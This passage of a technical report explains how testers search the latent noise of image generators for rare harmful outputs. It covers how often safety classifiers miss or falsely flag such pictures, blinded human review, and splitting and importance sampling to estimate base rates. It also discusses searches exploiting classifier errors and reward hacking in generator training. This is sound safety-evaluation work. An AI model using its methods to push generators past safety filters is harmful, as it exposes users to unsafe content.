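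Larger gains in the score being optimized don't always come with larger losses on other measures. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, used a generator that builds a picture in 13 stages, from coarse to fine, and kept the most promising partial pictures at each stage. With 390 pictures per prompt, this search raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 7.75, while the CLIP score fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Random search with the same number of pictures raised the aesthetic score only to 7.19, and its CLIP score also fell to 0.67.

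They also found that the best score in random search rises with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each doubling of the pictures raises the best score by about the same amount. At the rate they found, random search would need roughly 20,000 pictures per prompt to reach a score of 7.75. A guided search can therefore reach scores that few testers would see in random samples, and nobody may have checked the classifier at those scores.

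Searches that use the scoring model's gradients can go wrong in a more extreme way. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes how they drift towards images full of fine-grained noise that scores well but means nothing to people. A genetic algorithm doesn't use these gradients, so it is probably less likely to find such patterns. It can still exploit a score in cruder ways, as when Jajal and colleagues rewarded small files and got nearly blank pictures.

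### How well safety classifiers agree with people

The harm classifiers that a tester might use for scoring often disagree. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) ran three common ones on the same generated pictures. For prompts meant to produce sexual content, Stable Diffusion's safety filter flagged 40% of the pictures, NudeNet flagged 36% and Q16 flagged 6%. For violent content, the figures were 38%, 26% and 20%. The rates differ partly because the classifiers cover different content; NudeNet, for example, detects only nudity.

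Classifier performance also depends on the kind of harm. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures in 11 categories. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe pictures caught, and has a maximum of 1. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm.

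Classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on AI-made pictures, partly because of artistic styles and grids of several images. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli, 2025) describes a similar problem. In its example, a standard CLIP model gave the higher score to the worse of two artificial infrared pictures. After being retrained on infrared images, the model gave the better picture a clearly higher score.

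A classifier may do worse during a search than its published accuracy suggests, because the search may return pictures that are even harder to classify than those in a benchmark. Qu and colleagues left out 2,031 of the 7,117 AI-made pictures they had collected, mainly because those pictures were too blurred or garbled to label as safe or unsafe. An unconstrained search can easily produce such pictures.

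Classifiers usually label distorted pictures as safe, but they sometimes flag one as harmful. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called Moderation API, which they chose because it agreed best with human labels. It labelled 99.4% of the distorted pictures from a set of unsafe prompts as safe. If a generator often makes distorted pictures and the classifier flags the other 0.6%, these false flags will vastly outnumber harmful outputs that occur once in a million images.

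General-purpose models that read both text and images often make better judges. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 of them multiple-choice questions about images, most of them AI-made. On questions about harmful content and fairness, Gemini 3 Pro was right 93% of the time, compared with 90% for the best of five human experts. The models did worse on political content, where the best got 84% of questions right and GPT-5.2 got 42%. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

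An accuracy of 93% on a fairly balanced set of questions doesn't show how often a judge would wrongly flag ordinary pictures. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on average when a picture differed from what its prompt had asked for. When the models got these questions wrong, they chose the answer that fitted the prompt 89% of the time, although they had not seen the prompt. The researchers caution that these pictures may simply have been harder to judge. Even so, this tendency could hide the mismatches that a test for rare failures looks for, such as a violent picture from an innocent prompt.

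A classifier that misses harmful pictures also steers the search away from them. GPT-4V, the best classifier in Qu and colleagues' test, failed to recognise some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. If it scored such pictures as harmless, the genetic algorithm would discard them, and a later check of the highest-scoring pictures would not find them.

### Combining several classifiers

Requiring two classifiers to agree can remove most false hits if they make different mistakes. Suppose one picture in a million is harmful, and each classifier catches every harmful picture but also wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one harmless picture in a million, and about half the shared flags will be right. But if the second classifier repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, only about one shared flag in a hundred will be right.

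Classifiers with similar designs and training data often share mistakes. The outline-based classifier helped SAGE so much because it used different features of the picture from the others.

Even quite different scores can miss the same faults. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to raise a human preference score, an object detector's score, or both. Combining the two gave more balanced results, but the pictures still had duplicated limbs and merged objects, which neither score reliably penalised.

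An ensemble can also miss harmful images. If three classifiers each catch 80% of harmful images independently, all three will flag only 51% of them. Averaging their scores removes the need for all three to agree, but it lets one very high score make up for two doubtful ones.

### Keeping a classifier out of the search

A classifier that has no influence on the search gives a fairer check, because the search has not selected pictures for that classifier's mistakes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*. They used one classifier's gradients to guide the generator towards a chosen class, a second classifier to pick the best of several results, and a third to measure how many of the picked images belonged to that class.

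| Pictures to choose from | Same classifier guides and picks | Different classifiers guide and pick |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

A second classifier helped even though its design was similar to the first's. But it chose which pictures to keep, so the search could also exploit its mistakes. Only the third classifier was independent, and it rejected about half of the final choices, even when the second had eight pictures to choose from.

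A tester should therefore set one classifier aside until the search is over. If the tester repeatedly changes the search to improve that classifier's results, it becomes part of the selection process. Even an independent classifier has its own false flags and may make some of the same errors as the first, so its agreement is not enough to confirm that a rare output is harmful.

### Penalising unnatural images

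Another option is to lower the score of pictures that look unnatural. Penalising implausible latent vectors doesn't do this reliably, because a plausible vector can still produce a picture that the classifier scores too highly. The gradient method examined in *Spectral Evolution Search* penalised implausible noise, but strange textures still appeared as the search continued.

A penalty on the picture itself is more direct, but many existing scores can't detect visual faults. Hong and colleagues made 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one flawed picture. The eight existing scores they tested rated the clean picture higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They then used about 200 example pictures to develop instructions for a vision-language model to look for visual faults. This model rated the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs, and adding its score during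 training made the generator's pictures more realistic.

At 80%, many flawed pictures would still get through, and a search could also exploit the new score. The penalty can also remove real findings, because a picture of graphic violence is still harmful if a hand has six fingers. Using visual quality to set the review order is safer than automatically discarding every flawed picture.

### Blinded human review

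A confirmed hit is an image that scores above the threshold and that an independent reviewer also places in the target class. For harmful content, that reviewer should normally be a person. *RISE* (2026), a study of red-teaming for recent image generators, used full manual review when the success rate was below 10%, because most flags could then be false. This included self-injury in DALL·E 3, where the confirmed rate was 0.9%.

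Reviewers can also make mistakes, especially if they expect to find harmful pictures, so they should not know a picture's score or whether it came from the search. The tester can mix the search results with random pictures from the same generator and known examples of the target class. The share of random pictures that reviewers flag gives an upper limit on their false-flag rate, and the share of known examples they fail to flag shows how often they miss real hits.

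Suppose 1,000 flagged pictures include one that is harmful, and a reviewer recognises it but also wrongly confirms 1% of the others. About 11 pictures pass, of which one is harmful. If three such reviewers work independently and the majority decides, an average of 0.3 harmless pictures pass, so about three-quarters of the confirmed pictures are harmful. The review takes 3,000 judgments, or a little over eight hours at ten seconds each. Legal limits rule out this sort of review for some kinds of picture.

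In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated, because a borderline picture is likely to confuse all of them. They may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Qu and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.47. In *RISE*, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. For DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.37 for graphic violence and only 0.24 for hate.

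More reviewers can reduce careless mistakes, but they can't settle a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Written criteria with examples help, as long as the tester sets them before seeing the results. The tester should also report unanimous and split decisions separately, particularly for hateful content, where a majority vote can hide a lot of disagreement.

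## How likely is a discovered output in ordinary use?

A confirmed hit proves that the generator can produce the target class from one latent vector. The base rate depends on how many other vectors do the same, and a single hit is almost no evidence of that number. A tester can check whether the vector looks like an ordinary draw and whether similar vectors give the same result. Estimating the base rate requires a different kind of search that tracks probabilities as it runs.

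### Density and probability

The prior gives every latent vector a density, but the chance of drawing any exact vector is practically zero. The base rate is the probability of drawing any vector that produces the target class, which is the density integrated over the region of all such vectors. The density at one vector doesn't show how large that region is.

With a standard Gaussian prior, a latent vector's density depends only on its norm, so two vectors with the same norm have the same density even if one produces a digit that appears in one in ten pictures and the other produces a digit that appears in one in a billion.

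Density can also mislead when latent vectors have different norms. For Stable Diffusion, the density at the origin is about 10³⁵⁵⁸ times that of a typical draw. But *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak, 2018) showed that a generator almost never receives vectors from near the origin during training, so it may produce unrealistic pictures from them.

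A picture's high density under a diffusion model doesn't mean that the model is likely to produce it in ordinary use. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that searches for high-density pictures. It returned cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, even when the training data contained no such images. Ordinary samplers don't produce these pictures.

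### Checking the latent vector

Plausibility checks can still rule out vectors that the prior would never produce. Each check measures one feature of the vector and compares it with the range for draws from the prior. For each check, the table gives the range that covers about 95% of draws of a 16,384-number vector, and an example of an implausible vector that would pass.

| Check | Usual range | Implausible vector that passes |
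|---|---|---|
| Norm | 126.6 to 129.4 | Every entry is 1 |
| Mean of the entries | −0.015 to 0.015 | Half the entries are 1 and half are −1 |
| Variance of the entries | 0.98 to 1.02 | Half the entries are 1 and half are −1 |
| Largest gap from the bell curve (Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) | Below 0.011 | A genuine draw with its entries sorted by size |
| Correlation between neighbouring entries | −0.015 to 0.015 | A genuine draw pushed far in one hidden direction |

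Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, tested the first of these examples on a version of Stable Diffusion and on Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model produced a proper picture from a vector that had the most likely norm but all entries equal. Random vectors rescaled to the same norm gave realistic pictures.

They recommend normality tests, which compare the whole distribution of the entries with a Gaussian. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the share of entries below any given value and the share expected under a Gaussian. Bodin and colleagues applied it to vectors recovered from 200 photographs by inversion. Many of these vectors reproduced their photograph well but failed the test badly, so a good picture does not show that its latent vector is ordinary.

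Normality tests ignore the order of the entries, but diffusion noise has a spatial layout. Sorting a draw from the prior by size leaves the test result unchanged but turns the noise into a smooth gradient that the prior would almost never produce. Measuring the correlation between neighbouring entries detects this, and would also detect the recovered vectors described in *There and Back Again*.

The last row of the table is the hardest case to detect. Suppose the score rises along a direction that involves all 16,384 entries equally, with positive and negative signs in no visible pattern. A search that pushes a vector 9.4 standard deviations in this direction, as the earlier evolutionary search could, changes each entry by only 0.07. A vector drawn from the prior would practically never lie that far along the direction, but the pushed vector still passes every check in the table, and only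 someone who knew the direction could detect the push.

Optimisation makes such cases likely because it changes whatever affects the score. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that noise optimised for a high score sometimes produced pictures outside the range the model had learned. They reduced the problem by penalising improbable noise, but such a penalty covers only the features it measures.

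A p-value of 0.4 in a normality test means that 40% of genuine draws would deviate from the bell curve at least as much. This figure is not the picture's chance of appearing, and that chance can't be calculated from it.

### Redrawing nearby vectors

A more informative check is whether the hit survives small changes to the vector. Liu and colleagues did this with some of the distorted pictures that SAGE found. The latent vectors passed several plausibility checks, and other vectors from the same connected regions gave similarly distorted pictures. Random sampling also produced such pictures, confirming that they occur in ordinary use.

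A black-box tester can run a local test with the safe mutation by making perhaps 100 new versions of the successful vector at each of several values of b, generating their images, and counting how many still belong to the target class. At b = 1, the new vectors are fresh draws, so the share of images in the target class estimates the base rate.

The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which a picture belongs to the target class if the first entry of its vector exceeds a limit. The limit is 1 for a common target and 5 for a very rare one. The original hits have first entries of 1.5 and 5.2, close to the average for each target.

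| Mutation size b | Still a hit, common target | Still a hit, rare target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 3% |
| 1 (fresh draws) | 16% | 0.00003% |

At b = 0.1, the two targets look almost the same, although one is more than 500,000 times as common as the other. The local test can therefore show that a hit doesn't depend on one exact set of numbers, but it can't measure the base rate. Larger mutations separate the two targets better, but a tester who saw 16% at b = 0.5 might easily guess that the rare target was fairly common.

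If nearly all hits disappear at b = 0.1, the successful region is very small or has an intricate shape. This can happen because nearby noise vectors can give dissimilar distributions of pictures, as *MIRA* (2025) proves. The target could still be fairly common if many such regions are scattered through the latent space.

### What finite seeds imply

Ordinary software computes the latent vector from a seed, so the generator can receive only as many vectors as there are seeds. Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, examined how popular tools turn seeds into noise. Many use PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to generate the noise on the computer's main processor. In that case, PyTorch uses only the last 32 bits of the seed, which leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible noise vectors for a given picture size. The affected tools include ComfyUI, InvokeAI and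 some configurations of the Diffusers library. The reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws from only 100,000 seeds.

Mächtle and colleagues studied a security risk: when the set of possible seeds is small, an outsider can work out which one produced a published picture, which helps in recovering the secret prompt. The team recovered the seeds of about 95% of the pictures they studied, taking 140 minutes for each. Searching 4.3 billion seeds in that time means testing roughly 500,000 per second, far too fast to generate a picture for each one, so the result doesn't show that a safety tester could check 4.3 billion pictures in 140 minutes.

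The number of seeds limits how rare an output can be and still occur with a given prompt. If each seed has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the target, about 4,300 of the 2³² seeds will produce it. If the chance is one in 10¹², the expected number is 0.004, so the prompt probably has no such seed. Across a million prompts with the same odds, however, about 4,300 would have one.

With only 100,000 possible seeds, a tester can try them all for a given prompt and settings. At one second per picture, this takes 28 hours on one machine and gives the exact base rate, apart from any mistakes in judging the pictures. This rate can differ sharply from the rate under the Gaussian prior. If an output has a probability of one in a million under that prior, no seed would produce it for about 90% of prompts. For most of the other prompts, exactly one seed would produce it, so users would see it once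 in 100,000 pictures on average.

A vector found by a genetic algorithm almost certainly doesn't match one generated from any seed. Stable Diffusion's vectors contain 16,384 numbers, and even the closest of the 4.3 billion seeded vectors would typically have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the discovered one. Users of software that accepts only seeds would therefore never receive the discovered vector. They could still get the same kind of picture if the surrounding region that produces it were large enough to include some seeded vectors, which again depends on the region's probability.

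### Turning the search into an estimate

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability by breaking it into several larger ones. Physicists were using the idea by 1951, and engineers know a version of it as subset simulation. Like a genetic algorithm, it keeps a population of vectors and favours those with high scores, but it has stricter rules for choosing and changing them.

Take the rare target again, a first entry above 5, which has a probability of 2.9 in 10 million. With a population of 1,000, the adaptive version works as follows:

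1. Draw 1,000 vectors from the prior and score their pictures.
2. Set a threshold that only the top 100 exceed, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy survivors at random, regardless of their scores, until there are 1,000 vectors again.
4. Apply the safe mutation to each vector and score the new picture. If the score is above the threshold, keep the new vector. Otherwise, keep the old one. Repeat this several times.
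5. Return to step 2, and continue until the next threshold would be above 5. Then count the share of vectors that score above 5.

The first threshold would be about 1.28, because a tenth of random draws exceed it. The next five would be about 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each stage keeps one vector in ten, so after six stages the running probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. About 29% of vectors above 4.75 are also above 5, so the final estimate is 0.000001 × 0.29, or 2.9 in 10 million.

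The multiplication is valid only if the population at each stage is a fair sample of the prior above the current threshold. Random copying doesn't favour any of the survivors, but it creates duplicates, which step 4 spreads out. The safe mutation leaves the prior unchanged and is as likely to move from one region to another as to move back. Rejecting only the moves that fall below the threshold therefore leaves the distribution above it unchanged.

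A larger mutation size b changes the vector more, but fewer moves stay above the threshold. For a typical survivor of the sixth stage, about 96% of moves succeed with b = 0.1, though each changes the vector very little, and only about 18% succeed with b = 0.5. The tester can adjust b between stages to keep a reasonable share of moves successful.

With ten moves per vector at each stage, the procedure generates 61,000 pictures. If the moves made the vectors nearly independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 24%. Random sampling would need about 62 million pictures to be as precise. But ten moves would leave many vectors closely related, so the error would be larger. The simple evolutionary search described earlier reached the same target with about 500 pictures, so measuring the probability takes over a hundred times as many pictures as finding one example.

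Like a genetic algorithm, multilevel splitting needs a score that rises towards the target. If all pictures outside the target class have the same score, there is no intermediate threshold to set. Splitting can also miss part of the target. Suppose most 7s come from a small region surrounded by vectors with low scores. Most runs will discard the vectors near that region early on and give estimates that are too low. An occasional run will keep some of them and give a much higher estimate. The average over many runs may be about right, but a tester who does only a few runs could be badly misled, even if their results agree.

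If the generator adds fresh noise during sampling, the latent vector has to include that noise as well as the initial noise, so the tester needs to control both.

### Genetic operators that break the estimate

Several standard parts of a genetic algorithm make the population an unfair sample:

- **Tournaments** copy high-scoring survivors more often than others, so the next stage looks easier than it is and the estimate comes out too high.
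- **Elitism** has a similar effect, because it protects a vector on account of its score.
- **Adding noise without shrinking the vector** changes the distribution from which the vectors come.
- **Ordinary crossover**, even by swapping entries, doesn't preserve the distribution above the threshold, because after selection the entries may depend on one another.

A modified crossover can work. It swaps the same randomly chosen entries between two survivors and accepts the swap only if both resulting vectors score above the threshold. Otherwise, both parents stay unchanged.

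The tester can also bias the estimate by restarting unsuccessful runs and reporting only the successful ones. A run that never reaches the target contributes an estimate of zero, so leaving it out makes the average too high.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws vectors from a distribution that produces the target more often than the prior does, then corrects for the change. If the prior has density f and the new distribution has density g, a hit at z counts as f(z)/g(z) and a miss counts as zero. The average over all draws estimates the base rate.

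In the same example, the tester could shift the average of the first entry from 0 to 5 and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. About half the draws would then be hits. A hit with a first entry of exactly 5 would count as 0.0000037, and hits with larger first entries would count as less. About 570 pictures would give an estimate with a 10% standard error, whereas random sampling would need roughly 350 million.

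This works so well because the tester knows which direction matters. In a real generator, the search has to learn the new distribution, and small errors in thousands of dimensions add up. For example, if the spread of all 16,384 entries is 1% too large, averaging the weights reliably takes about 24 times as many draws. If the spread is 5% too large, a few draws have almost all the weight, and a reliable average takes about 10³¹ times as many draws.

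El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, showed that the basic cross-entropy method can become inaccurate at about 15 dimensions. The method repeatedly fits a Gaussian to the best draws, much as CMA-ES does, and uses it for importance sampling. They tested it on a simple score that rises steadily in one direction, with a failure probability of 1.35 in 1,000. An improved version failed at about 30 dimensions, but when they adapted the spread in only one direction, the estimates stayed accurate to 200 dimensions and beyond. Some GANs have latent spaces of this size, but Stable Diffusion's is far larger.

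A genetic algorithm's population can't serve as an importance sample, because nobody can calculate the probability density its vectors were drawn from. An evolution strategy samples from a known distribution at each step, but it adapts that distribution to find high scores, so the importance weights may be too uneven to use.

### Results for classifiers and language models

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied multilevel splitting to neural networks to estimate how often a network would break a given rule when its inputs varied at random. The main test used a small network with six inputs that predicted whether two vehicles would collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of the 500 rules in this test could be broken.

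Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 rules, while random sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. The two methods agreed closely on the more common violations. Webb and colleagues also got good agreement on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, although inputs with more dimensions needed more moves per stage.

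Those runs were practical because the networks were fast. The collision test made 1,000 moves for each of 10,000 vectors, or 10 million network evaluations per stage. An image generator that takes one second per picture would need 116 days to complete a single stage.

Much of the recent work tries to improve the score that guides the stages. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to represent inputs so that failures and normal cases lie apart, then scores each input by how close it is to known failures. On handwritten digits with small random changes, the average probability of a misclassification was about 4.03 in 1,000. The five best versions of SCARCE estimated it at between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while a traditional subset simulation estimated 9.6. SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 queries and the traditional method used 447,000. Random sampling can measure a probability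 this high to within 10% using about 25,000 draws, so the experiment tested accuracy more than the ability to measure very rare failures.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how often a language model would give a forbidden answer when only a small share of its users attack it. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference values used for comparison were uncertain by about 28% in either direction. The rarity was also partly assumed, because they measured how often attacks succeeded and multiplied this by an assumed share of attackers, such as one in 1,000.

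Their method of correcting for classifier mistakes would be useful for images too. Splitting estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, which isn't the same as how often the picture is harmful. The correction is

true rate = rate above the threshold × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of pictures above the threshold that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of target pictures that score above the threshold. Suppose the estimated rate is 2.9 in 10 million, reviewers confirm 40% of the final pictures, and the classifier detects 80% of real cases. The corrected rate is 2.9 × 0.4 / 0.8, or about 1.5 in 10 million.

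Reviewers can estimate precision from the final population, since it is roughly a fair sample of what the generator produces above the threshold. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on pictures the classifier missed. The correction may also change with the kind of failure. When Wang and colleagues applied theirs to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42%, then fell back to 2.9% after they remeasured precision and recall.

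Under certain assumptions, the chance that the estimate is more than 20 times too high is provably at most 5%. There is no matching limit for underestimation, which is usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

Splitting has also been used to estimate much smaller probabilities in language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a benchmark for estimating how often a particular word or word fragment becomes a small model's top prediction on random text. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but allowed each method only 65,536. Importance sampling did best in their tests, although it is likely to fail if it can't find any input that triggers the output.

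*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. It searches the numbers inside the model instead of the text because those numbers change smoothly. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. An older method avoided zeros but systematically overestimated. Splitting was less biased overall, though its errors varied more from one output to another. The best method depended on how errors were penalized, and the older one won when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

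Nobody knows the true distribution of the numbers inside a language model, so splitting had to fit an approximate one. The fit was poor in the extremes, which caused some of the method's worst underestimates. An image generator doesn't have this problem, because the tester knows the exact distribution of its latent vectors.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed question. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling. In one example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

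In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If image prompts behave similarly, a precise estimate for one prompt would be a poor guide to others that mean the same thing.

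### Results for diffusion models

The closest work on diffusion models is *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability of extreme weather events in a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator. Its method, DireSMC, pushes the partly denoised samples towards the event at each step and gives each sample a weight that records how much the push changed its probability. It regularly copies samples with large weights and drops those with small ones.

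The test covered Julys that were both unusually hot and unusually dry in the Pacific Northwest of North America. Each run used 1,024 samples, and about 10 million random samples supplied the true values. The saving in the last column accounts for the extra computation needed to guide each sample.

| True probability | Average estimate divided by true value | Saving over random sampling |
|---|---|---|
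| 3.1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 9 times |
| 2.1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 47 times |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

The estimate is correct on average even if the guidance is poor, but individual runs become less reliable. DireSMC also needs the model's internal predictions and gradients, so it isn't a black-box method. The events were simple, since each depended on regional averages of temperature and humidity. A harm classifier's score may be much less smooth.

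*Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) uses importance sampling to study tropical cyclones. The method worked only with weak guidance and repeated sampling, because stronger guidance made the importance weights too uneven. Guiding the model towards the probability of a cyclone but then measuring wind speed added uncertainty. A similar problem could arise if one classifier guided an image search and a different one labelled outputs as harmful.

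None of these experiments estimates how often an image generator produces unwanted pictures. The method suits this task in some ways, because latent vectors vary continuously and have a known prior. The main obstacles are the time each picture takes to generate and the need for a score that rises as pictures get closer to the target. At one second per picture, a run of 61,000 pictures would take about 17 hours. It would take less than a minute on the fast digit GAN that Maryam and colleagues tested, so the digit experiment suggested earlier could also be used to check whether the estimates are right.

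### When the test finds nothing

When n random draws contain no hits, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the base rate, but the limit is weak if n is small. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a test of a generator on 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. None of the pictures were unsafe for 57% of the prompts, some were for 40%, and all were for 2%. With only 16 seeds, a prompt that never produced an unsafe picture could still have a failure rate as high as 17%.

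The limit also assumes that the check recognises every hit. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8n). If the draws are spread over many prompts, the limit applies to the average across those prompts. With 10,000 clean pictures from 1,000 prompts, the average failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but one prompt could still fail a quarter of the time without any of its ten pictures showing a failure.

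When a genetic search fails to find an output, only its first population can set an upper limit on the base rate, and only if that population was drawn from the prior. Ten separate failed runs with 100 starting vectors each include 1,000 random draws, which limit the base rate to about 3 in 1,000. The tens of thousands of images generated afterwards do not lower this limit, because they are not random draws from the prior.

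Multilevel splitting can put an upper bound on the target's base rate even when it fails to reach the target. Suppose it stops making progress after four stages, when it estimates that one in 10,000 pictures scores above the last threshold. If all target pictures score above that threshold, their base rate is at most about one in 10,000. This bound depends on the estimate being accurate, and it doesn't cover harmful pictures that the classifier gives a low score.

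Webb and colleagues stop their search when the running probability falls below a chosen minimum and then report zero. They describe this as statistical evidence that violations are extremely rare, not proof that none exist. They also warn that a zero result offers little protection against someone who deliberately searches for failures, because they can find an input that random use would almost never supply.

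## What access does the method need, and how does it compare with searching prompts?

The genetic algorithm needs control of the latent vector but not the generator's weights or gradients. The main commercial image services accept a prompt and, in some cases, a seed, but don't offer control of the latent vector.

The table shows four levels of access. Each level includes everything in the rows below it.

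| Access | What the tester can choose | Ways to search the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Any part of the process | Gradient search, genetic algorithm, random search |
| Latent vector | The prompt and the starting noise | Genetic algorithm, random search |
| Seed | The prompt and an integer | Random search with repeatable results |
| Prompt only | The prompt | Random search |

Researchers use "black-box" for more than one of these levels of access. Jajal and colleagues use it for methods that set the initial noise and see only the finished picture. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a tester who can only send prompts. A method that is black-box in Jajal and colleagues' sense may therefore be impossible to run on a service that accepts only prompts.

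The tester also needs to see every picture. If a service withholds pictures that its filter flags, it hides the highest-scoring ones, which the algorithm would otherwise use as parents. Testing the generator itself requires access to its unfiltered pictures.

### Why evolving seeds doesn't work

A genetic algorithm relies on children resembling their parents, but neighbouring seeds give unrelated noise. In *Text to Image seed*, a documentation page from the image service imgix, the same prompt about ocean waves gives different pictures with seeds 3 and 4. Averaging two seeds or swapping their digits produces a new seed whose noise is unrelated to either parent's.

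In the earlier example, where the target requires a first entry above 5, evolving seeds would succeed in about one in 7,000 runs of 500 pictures, compared with nearly 90% of runs for evolving latent vectors.

The exception is a tester who knows exactly how the software turns seeds into noise. They can calculate the noise for billions of seeds without making any pictures, and pick the seeds whose noise lies furthest in a promising direction. Out of 2.1 billion seeds, about 600 would give noise with a first entry above 5. But the tester would first have to learn which direction is promising, probably from an open copy of the same model, and with that copy they could set the latent vector directly.

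Seeds are more useful for comparing prompts. If a tester runs two prompts with the same seeds, both start from the same noise, so chance affects their scores in similar ways. If the two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across seeds, the tester needs only a fifth as many pictures as with separate random draws to measure the difference between their average scores equally precisely.

### What commercial services accept

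As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Create image*, the reference page for its current image models, lists no input for a seed or latent vector. Users can set the prompt, size, quality and similar options, and request up to ten images at a time.

Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images* describes a seed setting for Imagen, one of Google's image generators. The seed can be any integer from 1 to 2,147,483,647, but Imagen accepts one only if the user turns off the watermark. The page doesn't list a latent vector as an input. By default, a language model also rewrites the user's prompt, so a tester has to turn this off to hold the prompt fixed.

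It is less clear whether users can set a seed for Google's newer Gemini image models. The examples in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* set the picture's shape and size but not a seed, but Scenario, a platform that offers other companies' models, lists a seed setting for a Google image model. The documentation for LangChain, a programming library, also includes a seed for Google's models, but warns that the same seed may not always give the same response.

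Support varies on other platforms too. According to Runware's *Seed*, about half of the image and video models on that platform accept a seed.

### Generators with no single starting vector

Some generators have no latent vector to evolve, whatever access the tester has. A token-by-token generator builds a picture from small units called tokens, much as a language model builds text from fragments of words. It draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the tokens already drawn, so randomness enters throughout the process instead of all at the start.

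Riise and colleagues searched this kind of generator by choosing among tokens. At each stage, their best method, beam search, completes each partial picture in several ways and continues from the partial pictures that led to the best scores. Candidates share the computation for their common early stages, so beam search made 195 pictures with 1,365 passes through the network, compared with 2,535 for random search. But it requires more access than setting a latent vector, because the tester must be able to pause the generator and restart it from a chosen point.

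Riise and colleagues suggest that continuous noise may be fundamentally unsuited to such searches, because random search beat guided methods in an earlier study of diffusion models. This conclusion is probably too strong, since that study tested hill climbing and related methods but not genetic algorithms, and Jajal and colleagues' genetic algorithm, CoSyNE, did beat random search.

In principle, a genetic algorithm could evolve the random numbers that select the tokens, since the same list of numbers would always give the same picture. But changing an early number can alter the probabilities of every later token, so a child's picture may look nothing like its parent's. Mutating only the later numbers might work better in generators that draw from coarse to fine, because the overall composition would stay the same.

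Diffusion samplers that add fresh noise at every step have a similar problem. With 50 steps, Stable Diffusion would use more than 800,000 random numbers per picture instead of 16,384. A tester with full access could evolve all of them, or fix the noise in the later steps and evolve only the initial noise. Fixing the later noise makes results repeatable but limits the search to pictures possible with that particular noise.

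Some commercial systems have other sources of randomness. Google says its Gemini 3 image models produce interim images to refine the composition before making the final one. Some of these models can also look up information online. Fixing the noise for the final image would not hold these earlier steps constant.

### Who can run the search

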